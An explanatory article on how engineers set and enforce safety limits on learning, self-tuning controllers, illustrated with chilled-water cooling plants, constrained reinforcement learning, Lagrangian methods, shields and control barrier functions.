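# Hard limits around controllers that learn and tune themselves

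## What is a learning controller, and what does it mean to put limits around it?

A controller is a device or program that adjusts a machine to keep a measured quantity, such as temperature or pressure, where people want it. For most of the history of automatic control, engineers wrote the rule that the controller followed. In a learned controller, a program fits the rule to records of how the machine has behaved, and in many cases keeps refitting it while the machine runs. Operators normally set limits on a learned controller before they install it. Those limits and the mechanisms that enforce them make up the controller's envelope.

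Learned controllers are still uncommon in physical plants. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning for Economics* (Rawat, 2026) found that working applications outside games, robotics and language models are rare, and that few are adequately documented. Building cooling is one of the exceptions. *Controlling Commercial Cooling Systems Using Reinforcement Learning* (Luo, Paduraru and colleagues, 2022) describes a learned controller that DeepMind, Google and the building-equipment company Trane ran on the cooling plants of a university campus and a complex with shops, restaurants, flats and a clinic. It was adapted from a system Google had built for its own data centres. Cooling plants make a good example because the equipment is ordinary and the physics is easy to follow.

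### The plant and its feedback loops

A chilled-water plant moves heat out of a building through two loops of water. In the first loop, cold water runs to coils inside the building and takes up heat from the air that fans blow across them. A chiller, which works like a kitchen refrigerator, transfers that heat to the second loop, the condenser water. The condenser water carries the heat to a cooling tower outdoors, where evaporation releases it into the air. Large buildings have several chillers, towers and pumps, partly for capacity and partly to keep the building cool when one fails.

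Each chiller has a setpoint, which is the target temperature for the water it sends out, say 44°F (about 7°C). A sensor measures the actual temperature, and the controller adjusts how hard the compressor works based on the difference between the reading and the setpoint. That changes the temperature, which the sensor then measures again. This cycle is called a feedback loop. A boiler on a simple timer has no feedback loop, because it burns for its set two hours however warm the house is.

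The usual device for closing the loop is the PID controller, whose name stands for proportional, integral and derivative. It starts from the error e, here the number of degrees by which the water is too warm, and computes its output u from three terms:

u = K₁ · e + K₂ · (sum of e over time) + K₃ · (rate of change of e)

Suppose the water leaves at 46°F against a setpoint of 44°F. The proportional term raises the compressor's effort in proportion to the two-degree error. Used alone, it tends to settle with the water slightly too warm, because the effort it adds shrinks along with the error. The integral term adds up the error over time, so a small error that persists keeps raising the effort until the error is gone. The derivative term responds to the speed of change and reduces overshoot by easing the compressor back when the temperature is falling fast. Somebody has to choose the controller's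 three constants, called gains, to suit the plant. A PID controller needs no model of the building or the weather, and it doesn't decide whether 44°F is a sensible setpoint this afternoon.

### Fixed rules for choosing setpoints

In most plants, that decision follows a set of written rules called the sequence of operations. The rules determine which machines run, the order in which they start and stop, and their setpoints. Engineers program them into the building management system, the computer that supervises the building's equipment.

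ASHRAE (2021), the American society of heating and air-conditioning engineers, published a model sequence for chilled-water plants that shows how concrete such rules are. It suggests 60°F as a typical ceiling for the chilled-water setpoint, to be lowered if the chillers or the coils cannot work with water that warm. It also includes a lockout, an outdoor temperature below which the plant may not run, again typically 60°F where the building can cool itself with outside air. Starting a chiller takes a timed series of steps. In one common layout, when a large chiller is to replace a small one, the running chillers first cut their load to 75% of its current level, which may take up to five minutes. The condenser pump for the new chiller then starts. Half a minute later, the chilled-water pump slowly speeds up, and then the new chiller starts. The small chiller shuts down only after the new one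 has run properly for five minutes.

Rules like these contain a good deal of judgement, and this sequence includes commentary that explains some of it. The cut to 75% is there because a sudden change in load could make older chillers trip. According to the commentary, modern machines often do not need it, but engineers should "Leave it if unsure." A plant built today may therefore have a precaution meant for equipment it does not contain, but anyone who opens the document can find the precaution, read the reason for it and take it out.

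Fixed rules are coarse. For example, cooling the condenser water further makes the cooling tower's fans use more power and the chiller use less, and the best balance depends on the weather, the humidity, the building's load and the number of machines running. In a comparison that Luo and colleagues published, the existing sequence held the water temperature setpoint at one value, while the learned controller varied it and set it lower on average. A chiller's performance also declines over months or years as scale, dirt and corrosion affect its heat exchangers, and a cleaning then restores it at once. A fixed rule accounts for neither change unless an engineer rewrites it.

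### Learning by trial and reward

In reinforcement learning, a program uses experience to learn a rule for choosing actions. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning* (Bista, 2026) contrasts this with the more familiar kind of machine learning, in which a program trains on examples labeled with the correct answers. A reinforcement learning program acts, receives a number that scores what happened, and adjusts its rule, without being told the correct action.

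Four terms describe the set-up, and all four have a plain meaning in the cooling plant:

- The state is what the program has to go on at a given moment. Luo and colleagues used 50 measurements, selected from 176 available ones: temperatures, flow rates, which machines were on.
- The action is what the program can command. Theirs had twelve parts, among them the temperature setpoint of each chiller (between 40 and 52°F), the flow of condenser water, and the number of pumps and towers in use.
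- The reward is the score. In this case it was the energy the plant used in the next five minutes, with a minus sign in front, so that less energy meant a higher score.
- The policy is the rule that leads from states to actions. It is the thing the program learns.

A learning controller aims for the highest total reward over time, and the action with the highest immediate reward may not achieve that. In the system Luo and colleagues worked on, for example, operators let each chiller switch on and off at most once every two hours, to protect the machines. Switching one off saves energy immediately, but it may be a mistake if the building fills up forty minutes later and the remaining chillers cannot provide enough cooling. Luo and colleagues wrote rules by hand for this choice instead of leaving it to the learned policy, because most of the other settings required looking only five to fifteen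 minutes ahead. Bista lists data-centre cooling among tasks that continue indefinitely, so there is no final score as there is in a game.

A program that always repeats what has worked best so far gets no evidence about whether something else would work better. It has to try other actions now and then, which is called exploration. On a real plant, this means running machines in ways whose results are uncertain. In the Luo experiments, the controller explored in 5% of its decisions, or about fourteen times a day at one decision every five minutes. It chose even these actions from commands that already met the limits.

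As Rawat points out, the learned policy recommends setpoints, and the existing feedback controllers track them as they did before. The policy takes over the work of the sequence of operations but does not drive the compressors directly. This limits the ways it can go wrong, though it can still recommend a bad setpoint, which the controllers would then track.

### Controllers that tune themselves

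A controller is self-tuning if it changes its own parameters or policy during operation. The idea is much older than the current wave of machine learning. *From self-tuning regulators to reinforcement learning and back again* (Matni, Proutiere and colleagues, 2019) traces adaptive control to aircraft autopilots of the 1950s, which had to compensate for changes in how an aeroplane handles at different heights and speeds. Ship steering was another early use, where the controller had to adapt to the waves. In the paper's account, the classical self-tuning regulator and the modern learning program do much the same thing: they start with a model or a policy, collect data, and produce a better one, often while the system runs.

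They distinguish this from automatic tuning, where a procedure finds good gains for a PID controller once, at installation. Engineers who have to vouch for the plant can test a controller tuned this way and know that the same controller will be running next month. They can't know this about a PID controller that keeps re-estimating its gains from how the water responds.

The cooling controller of Luo and colleagues kept tuning itself while it ran. It retrained every day on all the data collected so far, and each day added around 300 new examples. This was partly because the plant kept changing, as sensors drifted, heat exchangers fouled, and engineers altered the software that passed commands to the equipment. A test result therefore described only the version of the controller running that day. Matni and colleagues note that one family of self-tuning methods has strong classical guarantees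 of stability and eventual optimality, but these are for linear systems, whose response is proportional to what one does to them. A chiller plant controlled by neural networks is far from meeting that condition.

### Why people set limits in advance

An operator could not independently judge each command before approving it. The program had twelve settings to choose, and trying only four values for each continuous one gives about ten million combinations. The limits on commands cut this to roughly 100,000 candidates, which the program scored at every step. It made 288 decisions a day and had one minute to turn fresh readings into each one. A person could look through the 288 commands that went out, but to judge whether each was a good choice, they would need to know what the alternatives would have done, and for that they would depend on the same model that made the choice.

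People can decide beforehand what the controller may do. Luo and colleagues found that a facility manager could easily recognise a violation in a given situation, but that listing every possible violation in advance, in mathematical form, was very difficult. Their list had 59 limits on commands and 24 limits on sensor readings.

An action constraint limits what the controller may command. In the cooling work, for example, the setpoint of a certain chiller must be at most 42°F. The program can check every command against this limit before sending it, so it can ensure that no command breaks the limit. It can't ensure that the water actually cools to 42°F, because that depends on the chiller.

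An observation constraint limits future sensor readings. For instance, the highest reading of a certain temperature sensor over the coming period must stay at or below 45°F. The program can't set these readings directly and has to predict them, because they depend on the weather and the building as well as on the command it chooses. In the Luo system, ten neural networks, trained on the same data from different starting points, each predicted the peak reading over the next fifteen minutes for every candidate command. For each candidate, the program averaged the predictions, added one standard deviation to account for disagreement among the networks, and discarded the command if the total exceeded the limit. With a limit of 45°F, an average prediction of 44.7°F and a standard deviation of 0.4°F, the total is 45.1°F, so the program discards the command even though the average is within the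 limit.

The limit is certain to hold only if the predictions are right. Because weather is partly random, Luo and colleagues did not guarantee that it would. They required that the controller never break an action constraint, but accepted that it would sometimes break an observation constraint by a small amount.

### Four places where a limit can act

Engineers can build a limit into the learning objective, so that training steers the policy away from violations. Rawat describes a program for compressing YouTube videos whose training score put staying within a data budget ahead of picture quality. Engineers can also let the policy choose only from a list of permitted commands, which *Provably Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2022), a survey, calls action masking. They can place a separate check between the policy and the equipment to block unsafe commands or replace them with safe ones. *Mechanical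 Conscience* (2026) and many other papers call this check a shield. Finally, engineers can have the system switch to another controller, usually the old sequence of operations, when the learned one breaks a limit too badly or finds no permitted command.

One plant can use several of these together. In the cooling experiments, the program discarded forbidden commands before choosing among the rest. The building management system then ran its own safety checks and could alter a command before it reached the machines. The operators could also switch the plant back to its fixed rules.

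People choose the numbers and assumptions that all these mechanisms rely on. Someone chose 45°F, the sensor it applies to, the fifteen minutes, and a safety margin of one standard deviation rather than two. *Towards Safe World Models* (2026), a survey of safety methods for systems that act on learned predictions, similarly notes that mathematical proofs of safety hold only under their stated assumptions about the system and the disturbances it meets. This leaves open whether setting the envelope keeps people in control of a plant that no one steers from moment to moment, or whether its behaviour is decided by judgements that few people examine, such as the size of a safety margin, the choice of sensor or an assumption in a model.

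## How are limits built into what the controller learns?

Most research on building limits into the learning objective uses a framework called the constrained Markov decision process. Eitan Altman's 1999 book of that name is the usual reference for the theory, and *Constrained Policy Optimization* (Achiam, Held and colleagues, 2017) applied it to neural network policies.

### Reward, cost and limit

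In this framework, the program receives a second number at each step besides the reward. This is the cost, which measures whatever the limit is about. For a cooling plant, an engineer might set the cost at 1 for every five-minute step in which the water is warmer than 45°F, and at 0 for all other steps. The engineer also chooses d, the highest total cost allowed. If R(π) is the total reward that a policy π earns in an average run, and C(π) is its total cost in an average run, the problem is:

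maximise R(π), subject to C(π) ≤ d

If a run is a day of operation and d = 2, the policy may let the water get too warm for an average of ten minutes a day. A plant with several limits has several costs, each with its own d. A discount factor γ just below 1, such as 0.99, usually gives later steps slightly less weight in the totals.

### A price on violations

Standard learning programs maximise a single score. The Lagrangian method combines the two numbers into one with a multiplier, λ, which is zero or positive:

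L(π, λ) = R(π) − λ · (C(π) − d)

This expresses the limit if each policy is judged by the λ that makes its score lowest. If a policy stays within the limit, the bracket is zero or negative, so λ = 0 gives the lowest score, which equals the reward. If a policy exceeds the limit, a larger λ always lowers the score further. A program that looks for the policy with the best score under the least favourable λ will therefore pick the one with the highest reward among those within the limit.

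For any given λ, this is ordinary reinforcement learning with r − λ · c as the reward at each step, because the remaining term, λ · d, is the same for every policy. The multiplier λ is the amount of reward that offsets one unit of c. If the reward counts kilowatt-hours saved and λ is 30, the policy will let the water get too warm for five minutes whenever that saves more than 30 kilowatt-hours.

Nobody knows the right price beforehand, so training alternates between two updates. The first improves the policy at the current λ. The second measures the average cost of the improved policy and corrects the price, using a small step size η:

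new λ = λ + η · (C(π) − d), or zero if that is negative

While the cost is above the limit, the bracket is positive and λ rises in every round, which increases the penalty for violations until the policy stops making them. When the cost is below the limit, λ falls and the policy can go back to increasing reward. SafePO's *Lagrangian Methods*, the documentation of a software library for these algorithms, gives an example with a limit of 25, a step size of 0.035 and a starting λ of 0.001. A run then has a cost of 50, so by the rule above λ rises by 0.035 × 25, to 0.876. In the library's next policy update, the cost's share of the combined weight on reward and cost rises from about 0.1% to 47%.

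If λ settles above zero, the average cost equals d. The limit is then binding, so moving it would change the policy, and λ is roughly the extra reward from allowing one more unit of cost. If λ settles at zero, the limit does not affect the policy.

### Violations during training

The multiplier rises only after the program has measured a violation. It usually starts at or near zero, so the first policies are trained mostly to maximize reward, with little weight on the limit. In *A Safe Reinforcement Learning Algorithm for Supervisory Control of Power Plants* (2024), the controller followed demand closely early in training but violated its limits on inlet and outlet temperature. As the multipliers grew, the temperatures came within those limits.

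Starting with a high λ only partly helps. Achiam and colleagues tried an initial value of 1,000 on simple simulated robots, which kept within the limit but sometimes earned much less reward. Later in training, a policy can also discover new behaviour for which the current λ is too low. In one of their tests, a four-legged robot kept roughly within its limit until about the 350th round of training, when it learned to run and the limited quantity rose sharply.

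In *Responsive Safety in Reinforcement Learning by PID Lagrangian Methods*, Stooke, Achiam and Abbeel (2020) explained the swings by treating training as a control problem. The update of λ adds up past violations, so it acts as a PID controller with only the integral term, which tends to overshoot and oscillate. They added the proportional and derivative terms, which damped the swings.

These violations do no harm when training takes place in a simulator, but on a working plant they are real. Wachi, Miyaguchi and colleagues (2025) warn in *A Provable Approach for End-to-End Safe Reinforcement Learning* that a program may take many unsafe actions there before it converges. One alternative is to train only on records of past operation, but Wachi and colleagues found that policies trained this way often missed their safety target, some by breaking the limit and others by being far too cautious.

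### Average limits and stricter ones

Even after training has settled, C(π) ≤ d limits only the average. If the limit is 0.1 violations per run, a policy that completes 99 clean runs and then has ten violations in the hundredth meets it exactly.

The best policy under an average limit can be erratic. *Reinforcement Learning with Almost Sure Constraints* (2021) gives an example in which each unit of reward brings one unit of damage, and the program decides after each unit whether to go on. Under a strict limit of 5, the best policy stops at 5 every time. Under an average limit of 5, the policy in the example goes on with probability 5/6 at each step. Its average damage is also 5, but about a third of its runs exceed 5, and about one in seven exceeds 10.

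Researchers have defined several stricter forms. The table applies them to the hundred runs above.

| Form of limit | Example | Do the hundred runs meet it? |
|---|---|---|
| Average | At most 0.1 violations per run, on average | Yes, exactly |
| Probability | At least 99% of runs free of violations | Yes, but not if the figure is 99.9% |
| Worst tail | At most 0.1 violations per run, on average, in the worst 5% of runs | No, the average there is 2 |
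| Every step | No violation at any step of any run | No |

*Towards Probabilistically Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) defines a limit on probability as a requirement that the plant stay within the permitted region for the whole run with a probability of at least 1 − δ. Someone has to choose δ and the length of a run. The length matters because a 1% chance of violation per day allows three or four bad days a year, while a 1% chance per year allows one bad year in a hundred. This kind of limit also ignores severity, so the bad run in the example could have a thousand violations instead of ten without changing whether the limit is met.

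A limit on conditional value at risk, which is the average cost over the worst few per cent of runs, does take account of severity. *Optimistic Exploration for Risk-Averse Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (2025) tested a new method that uses such a limit on simulated control of building energy, where the controller had to keep indoor temperatures within a band of one degree. An ordinary Lagrangian program earned the most reward. An existing program with the same kind of limit had the lowest costs and the lowest reward. The new method came between the two and still met its limit.

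The strictest form of limit must hold at every step with probability 1. *Safe Exploration in Reinforcement Learning* (2023) names planetary exploration and healthcare as fields that need it. A related form, in *A Survey of Constraint Formulations in Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2024), sets a cost budget that no run may exceed. Limits like these are harder to train for. A single λ can penalize only an average, so *Augmented Lagrangian Multiplier Network for State-wise Safety in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) uses a neural network to supply a separate multiplier for each state, and adds other mechanisms to keep training stable. Writing a strict limit into the problem also doesn't guarantee that the program will find a policy that meets it.

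### Constrained Policy Optimization

In 2017, Achiam and colleagues, then at Berkeley and OpenAI, proposed Constrained Policy Optimization (CPO), which is intended to keep every policy near the limit during training, not just the final one. At each small step, CPO uses data from the current policy to estimate how a change would affect reward and cost. It then makes the change that raises reward most while keeping the estimated cost within d and the new policy within a distance δ of the old one (here δ is a step size, not the probability above). If no such change exists, CPO takes a step that only lowers the cost. It recalculates the multiplier λ at each step, which avoids the delay of adjusting it gradually.

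The guarantee that comes with this is an upper bound on the average cost of the next policy:

C(new policy) ≤ d + √(2δ) · γ · ε / (1 − γ)²

Here ε is the largest change in expected cost, over all states, from choosing one action by the new policy instead of the old one. With γ = 0.99 and δ = 0.01, the bound allows the average cost to exceed the limit by about 1,400 times ε. This is a worst case, and in the original experiments the cost stayed much closer to the limit. But the bound applies only to the average, so any single run can exceed it. It also assumes that the program solves each step exactly, whereas the working version relies on approximations and samples. For this reason, Achiam and colleagues recommended a factor of safety. They added to the cost a predicted probability of entering an unsafe state soon.

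CPO did better in those experiments than the alternating updates, which often corrected too little or too much. Later results are less favourable. *Provably Optimal Reinforcement Learning under Safety Filtering* (Oh, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025) trained a simulated car to reach a goal without hitting pillars or walls. Over 100,000 steps, CPO had more violations than any of the three other methods, including a standard program that had no cost limit and whose runs ended at the first collision. CPO also took much longer to learn the task. *SteinGate* (2026) likewise found CPO at or above its cost limit for long stretches of training.

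### Recent comparisons

*Towards a Practical Understanding of Lagrangian Methods in Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Spoor, Serra-Gómez and colleagues, 2025) uses 2,480 training runs on eight simulated robot tasks to compare three ways of setting λ: a fixed value picked from a sweep of 25, the alternating update, and the PID version. In one task, a robot has to reach goals while avoiding hazards. The table shows averages over ten training runs.

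| Rule for λ | Reward (limit 25) | Cost (limit 25) | Reward (limit 10) | Cost (limit 10) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed value | 23.8 | 25.5 | 5.8 | 8.5 |
| Alternating update | 22.8 | 25.5 | 6.6 | 9.1 |
| PID update | 24.7 | 30.8 | 22.3 | 27.5 |

None of the three methods met the limit of 25, although two came very close. At the limit of 10, the same two stayed within it but lost about three quarters of their reward. The PID version kept its reward but reached almost three times the limit. The methods ranked differently on other tasks, and Spoor and colleagues found none that was best on all of them.

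The results also varied a lot between training runs with identical settings, so a method that meets the limit on average can still produce a policy that breaks it. A controller that retrains every day faces this risk each time. Spoor and colleagues ask whether users should train to a stricter limit than the one they need, since Lagrangian methods "are not strict constraint enforcers by design". If they did, someone would have to decide how much stricter to make it.

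Average costs can hide how violations are distributed. *Vision--Language Signals in Constrained RL* (2026), a study with a driving simulator, also counted the runs that broke the limit. With an unconstrained program, 74% of runs exceeded the limit and 68% exceeded it more than fourfold. CPO cut these figures to 14% and 10%, while the average reward fell from 1.45 to 0.11. Most CPO runs therefore stayed within the limit, but most of those that broke it did so more than fourfold. Three other constrained methods all met a limit of 25 on the easiest level, but their average costs on the next level were between 45 and 133.

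Building controllers show a similar trade-off, here between staying within temperature limits and saving energy, though existing rule-based controllers may also break the limits often. *Safe Deep Reinforcement Learning for Energy-Efficient HVAC Control in Multi-Zone Residential Buildings* (2026) simulated a year of heating and cooling and measured how often any zone was outside 20 to 26°C. Under the rule-based controller, this happened 46.6% of the time. One learned controller cut this to 15.4% but saved only 2.4% of the energy. Another saved 27.6% but had a zone out of range 37.8% of the time.

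### Fixed penalties and the choice of a weight

A simpler approach uses a fixed weight chosen by hand. The engineer subtracts this weight times the violation from the reward, without using d. This is common in building control, and a trial in Chinese data centres also used it. The review *From PID to Reinforcement Learning in Building HVAC Control* (2026) notes that such penalties give no hard guarantee for any single decision.

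Engineers usually know the limit they want but not how heavily to penalize a violation. A limit such as "no warmer than 45°F" can come from an equipment manual. The penalty weight has to convert between unlike quantities, such as degrees and kilowatts, and its effect on behaviour is hard to predict. In one of the robot tasks of Achiam and colleagues, a policy trained with a penalty weight of 1 ignored the limit, and one trained with a weight of 5 never learned to earn any reward. Engineers can sometimes measure a reasonable weight. One variant of the video-compression program in Rawat's survey used a weight of 0.005 on excess data, which was roughly the average rate at which the software traded picture quality for data.

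Chen, Mohorčič and colleagues (2026), in *Should Service Requirements Be Scalarized or Constrained When Minimizing Costs?*, measured the effect of a poor choice in simulated buildings. They began with controllers that use a model of the building to predict the result of each possible action and pick the one with the lowest cost, without learning a policy. One version had to keep every zone within its comfort band whenever the model showed this was possible. The other had a penalty, set in watts for each degree outside the band. On 30 training scenarios, a penalty of 10,000 watts per degree gave almost the same result as the strict version. At 3,000, the controller used 3% less energy and carbon, but the loss of comfort was six times as large. At 1,000, it practically stopped maintaining comfort.

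In theory, the threshold is the limit's shadow price, which is the extra cost of tightening the limit slightly. A penalty with a weight above that price has the same effect as a strict limit. The shadow price depends on the building and the climate, so a weight that suits one building may be too low for another. On 48 new buildings, the version with a weight of 10,000 scored 3.9% worse than the strict version overall and 11.6% worse in Phoenix. A very high weight avoids this problem, but the penalty then works as a strict limit.

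A high enough weight was not sufficient for learned policies either. Chen and colleagues used a reward that weighted comfort at about four times the shadow price, but the policy trained on it never learned to keep the temperatures in range. A policy with an adaptive λ did. A third policy, whose actions were corrected by a model before they took effect, met the requirement from the start but got worse with long training.

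*Position* (Ramirez, Hashemizadeh and Lacoste-Julien, 2025) shows that in some problems no penalty weight works. Its example is to minimize cos(x), for x between 0 and π/2, while keeping sin(x) at or below a limit such as 0.5. The solution is the point where sin(x) equals the limit. With a penalty of c · sin(x) instead of the limit, every c below 1 gives x = π/2, which breaks the limit, and every c above 1 gives x = 0, which is needlessly cautious. An adaptive multiplier can find the right point, but it needs damping.

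Their other objection is about accountability. If an engineer raises d from 2 to 4, anyone who reads the specification can see that the requirement is looser. Lowering a weight from 10,000 to 3,000 also loosens the requirement, but it looks like routine tuning, and there is no stated level to compare the result with. I think this is the stronger objection for a plant, because it holds even when a good weight exists.

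The case for penalties is stronger where the quantity is a preference rather than a requirement. Chen and colleagues found that when comfort counted for less in the score than its shadow price, a penalty with a suitable weight beat the strict limit by up to 28%.

Designers also have to decide which quantity to limit. The review of building control lists one study that reported an effect on comfort of less than 0.5°C, another that stayed within 1.2°C of the setpoint, and a third that kept the predicted share of dissatisfied occupants below 10%. Because these measures differ, the results can't be used to rank the three controllers by how well they kept to their limits.

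### Plants where one violation matters

Some limits allow brief violations. If the water in a cooling plant reaches 46°F for a few minutes, the building hardly warms up, so a limit on the average temperature may be enough. Other limits protect equipment that a single violation could destroy. Oh and colleagues argue that the constrained Markov decision process is the wrong framework for such limits, because it can permit rare but catastrophic failures.

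Setting d to zero causes trouble in training. Because the cost is never negative, C(π) − d can't be negative either, so λ can rise but not fall. Every violation therefore makes the policy permanently more cautious. The program also has less to learn from as violations become rare, as Hao, Liu and Xu (2026) point out in *Cone-Constrained Safe Policy Learning With Finite-Step Improvement Guarantees*. If a policy fails in one run out of 1,000, there is a 90% chance that 100 test runs will show no failure. Chemingui, Deshwal and colleagues (2025), in *Online Optimization for Offline Safe Reinforcement Learning*, describe very tight limits as a badly neglected problem that arises in areas such as industrial processes and energy systems.

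An operator can therefore expect a well-trained policy to keep the constrained quantity near its limit on average, in conditions like those it trained on. But training alone cannot guarantee that the next command is safe, so a plant that cannot tolerate a single violation also needs some kind of runtime check, as BCOOLER, the cooling controller of Luo and colleagues, had.

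## How does a shield block an unsafe action, and what does its guarantee rest on?

A shield checks each command against a model of the plant before the command reaches the equipment. It lets a command through only if the plant could still stay within all its limits afterwards, and it works the same way whatever method produced the policy. *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding* (Alshiekh, Bloem and colleagues, 2017) showed how to compute such a check automatically for a learning program, and later papers call its version the classical shield.

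### From a written rule to a safe set

The method needs a rule and a simplified model of the plant. An engineer writes the rule in temporal logic, which adds terms such as "always" and "at the next step" to ordinary logic. The rule can apply to every moment (the tank never holds less than one litre) or to a sequence of events (once the valve opens, it stays open for at least three seconds). If the rule is broken, it must be possible to identify a definite moment when that happened. "The water will eventually be cold" does not qualify, because the water may still cool down later, however long it has been warm.

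The model describes only what is relevant to the rule. For a rule about the level of a tank, it includes the flows in and out but not the cost of heating. It must list everything that can happen next in each state of the real plant, but it doesn't need probabilities. The list may also include events that never occur in the plant.

A program combines the rule and the model into a game with two players. One player represents the environment and can pick any event the model allows. The other picks the commands and loses as soon as the plant breaks the rule. A strategy that wins even when the environment deliberately picks the worst events will also keep to the rule when those events happen by chance in a real plant.

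The program solves the game by working backwards. It first marks every state that breaks the rule as lost. It then marks as lost every state from which the environment can force a lost state at the next step, whatever the command, and repeats this until it finds no more. The remaining states are the safe set. From each of them, at least one command keeps the plant inside the set whatever the environment does next, and the shield allows all such commands and no others.

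The safe set is usually smaller than the set of states that obey the rule. A car driving at full speed towards a cliff two metres away still obeys the rule against going over the edge, but no command can stop it in time, so the shield has to make it brake much earlier.

### The water tank

Alshiekh and colleagues illustrate this with a hot-water tank that holds 100 litres. Water flows out at up to 1 litre per second, depending on demand. When the inlet valve is open, water flows in at between 1 and 2 litres per second. The learned controller operates the valve and tries to use as little energy as possible, without knowing in advance how energy use depends on the water level. The tank must never overflow or run dry. To limit wear, the valve must also stay open or closed for at least three seconds after each switch.

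The worst case after opening the valve is that water comes in at 2 litres per second and nobody draws any, which adds six litres before the valve can close again. The rule requires the level to stay below 100, so in whole litres:

93 + 3 × 2 = 99, which is safe

94 + 3 × 2 = 100, which breaks the rule

The shield therefore blocks opening the valve when the level is above 93 litres, a limit that follows from the size of the tank, the three-second rule and the assumed maximum inflow.

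When the water level is low, the risky decision is to close the valve. The tank can lose 3 litres in three seconds with the valve closed, so closing it at 4 litres leaves at least 1, while closing it at 3 could leave the tank empty. When the level gets too low, the shield opens the valve and keeps it open until the tank holds at least 4 litres.

Whether the tank is safe depends on the water level, whether the valve is open, and how long ago it opened. At 96 litres with the valve closed, the tank is safe because water can only flow out. But if the valve opened one second ago, it has to stay open for two more, and four more litres may arrive. The controller has then lost the game because it can no longer rule out an overflow, even though the tank is not full and may not overflow.

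The game has 602 states, and the program computed the shield in less than a second. Alshiekh and colleagues also proved that the shield interferes as little as possible. It blocks a command only if some behaviour that the model allows could then lead to a violation whatever the controller did. In their tests, learning programs found the best policy for the tank both with and without the shield, but much sooner with it.

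Larger plants are harder to shield because the work grows exponentially with the number of quantities in the model, as Könighofer, Rudolf and colleagues (2022) note in *Online Shielding for Reinforcement Learning*. If each of the 50 measurements in the cooling system of Luo and colleagues could take only ten values, the plant would have 10⁵⁰ states. Könighofer and colleagues avoid the full calculation. While the system is on its way to its next decision, their method analyses only the states it could reach in the near future. However, the analysis may not finish in time, and a shield that looks only a few steps ahead may let the system enter a state in which every action is dangerous.

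### Listing safe actions or correcting unsafe ones

An engineer can place the shield before or after the policy. If the shield comes first, it lists the safe actions and the policy chooses from them, as in BCOOLER. The list changes at every step, and not every learning algorithm can work with a changing list.

A shield placed after the policy passes safe actions on unchanged and replaces unsafe ones. It can protect an already trained policy, which needs no information about the shield. The designer has to choose the replacement, which could be a fixed action such as braking, the safest action available, or the safe action that the policy rates highest. Alshiekh and colleagues suggest that the policy rank actions and the shield take the first safe one.

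Correcting the policy's actions complicates training. Suppose the policy proposes to open the valve, the shield keeps it closed, and a good reward follows. If the program credits the reward to the proposal, the policy never learns that opening the valve was a mistake. The program could instead penalize the proposal, but Alshiekh and colleagues point out that unsafe actions may remain in the final policy.

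Könighofer and colleagues tested shields on a two-player version of the computer game Snake. Shields improved performance during learning in every case. But in most experiments, policies trained with a shield behaved less safely once it was removed than policies trained without one, even when the program had penalised each blocked action. An operator who has trained a policy with a shield therefore has to keep the shield running, and cannot take a clean record with the shield as evidence that the policy is safe without it.

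### Control barrier functions

Temperatures and pressures vary continuously, so a table of states suits them poorly. Control engineers often use a control barrier function instead. This is a function h of the plant's state that is positive inside the limit, zero at the limit and negative beyond it. For a limit of 45°F on water temperature, the obvious candidate is:

h = 45 − temperature

The shield then requires every command to satisfy

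h(next) ≥ (1 − γ) · h(now)

where γ is a number above 0 and at most 1. At 43°F, h is 2. With γ = 0.25, the next value of h must be at least 1.5, so the next reading may be at most 43.5°F. In other words, each step may use up at most a quarter of the remaining distance to the limit. The table shows the warmest readings that the condition permits, starting from 43°F.

| γ | After 1 step | After 2 steps | After 3 steps |
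|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 43.2°F | 43.4°F | 43.5°F |
| 0.25 | 43.5°F | 43.9°F | 44.2°F |
| 0.5 | 44.0°F | 44.5°F | 44.8°F |
| 1 | 45.0°F | 45.0°F | 45.0°F |

*Predictive Control Barrier Functions for Discrete-Time Linear Systems with Unmodeled Delays* (2025) gives a short proof that this is enough. After k steps, h is at least (1 − γ)ᵏ times its starting value, so it never becomes negative if it starts at or above zero. The value of γ sets how early the shield begins to act. With a small γ, the shield slows the approach long before the limit, while with γ = 1 it only prevents the next step from crossing.

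When the policy proposes a command that fails the test, the shield usually sends the nearest command that passes. Suppose the policy proposes cutting a pump to 60% of full speed, and the model predicts 43.9°F at that speed and 43.5°F at 70%. The shield sends 70%. With many commands at once, it minimises the total squared change, which computers can do quickly. *Safe Execution of RL Policies via Acceleration-based CBF-QP Constraint Enforcement* (Muraccioli, Cariou and colleagues, 2026) reports a computation time of about a third of a millisecond per cycle for a humanoid robot with 19 joints.

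The nearest safe command now is not always the best one over time. *Non-Myopic Safety Filtering with Learned Intervention Cost-to-Go* (2026) criticises the usual method for ignoring how the present correction affects the corrections needed later. A small correction now may make a large one necessary in ten minutes. Delayed effects are another difficulty. *Robust Koopman Control Barrier Filters for Safe Actor-Critic Reinforcement Learning* (2026) explains that a robot's motors often change its acceleration rather than its position directly, so the next position hardly depends on the command. Engineers then need an extended condition that accounts for effects further ahead. A cooling plant has the same problem if a new setpoint takes several minutes to affect the water.

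The proof also requires that some available command always satisfies the condition. On a hot afternoon with every chiller at full power, the water may warm from 43 to 44°F whatever the controller does, so no command can keep it to 43.5°F. "Limit minus temperature" is a barrier function only if this can't happen under the model. Otherwise the engineer must find a different h, which amounts to finding the safe set. In the water tank, "100 minus level" would fail because it is still positive at 96 litres when the valve has just opened.

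Muraccioli and colleagues ran into this problem when they simulated their robot on uneven ground. Limits sometimes conflicted, leaving no command that satisfied all of them. This happened at a rate of about 5% with one version of the shield and 11% with another. When it did, the robot either damped its joints or followed the original policy with a cap on motor torque, and the formal guarantee no longer applied.

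### Shields for rules about probability

Many plants can't satisfy an absolute rule, because a pump may fail or a heatwave may arrive whatever the controller does. A classical shield blocks every action that could lead to a violation, however unlikely, so on such a plant it may block almost everything. A probabilistic shield blocks only actions whose risk exceeds a threshold.

*Easy-to-Use Shielding for Reinforcement Learning* (Pranger and Könighofer, 2026) describes a software library for building such shields. In one example, the user sets a horizon of 15 steps and a threshold of 5%. For each action in each state, the program computes the probability of a violation within 15 steps if the controller takes that action and then behaves as safely as possible. The shield blocks the action if this probability is above 5%. If the probability is above 5% for every action in a state, the shield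 allows only the least risky one.

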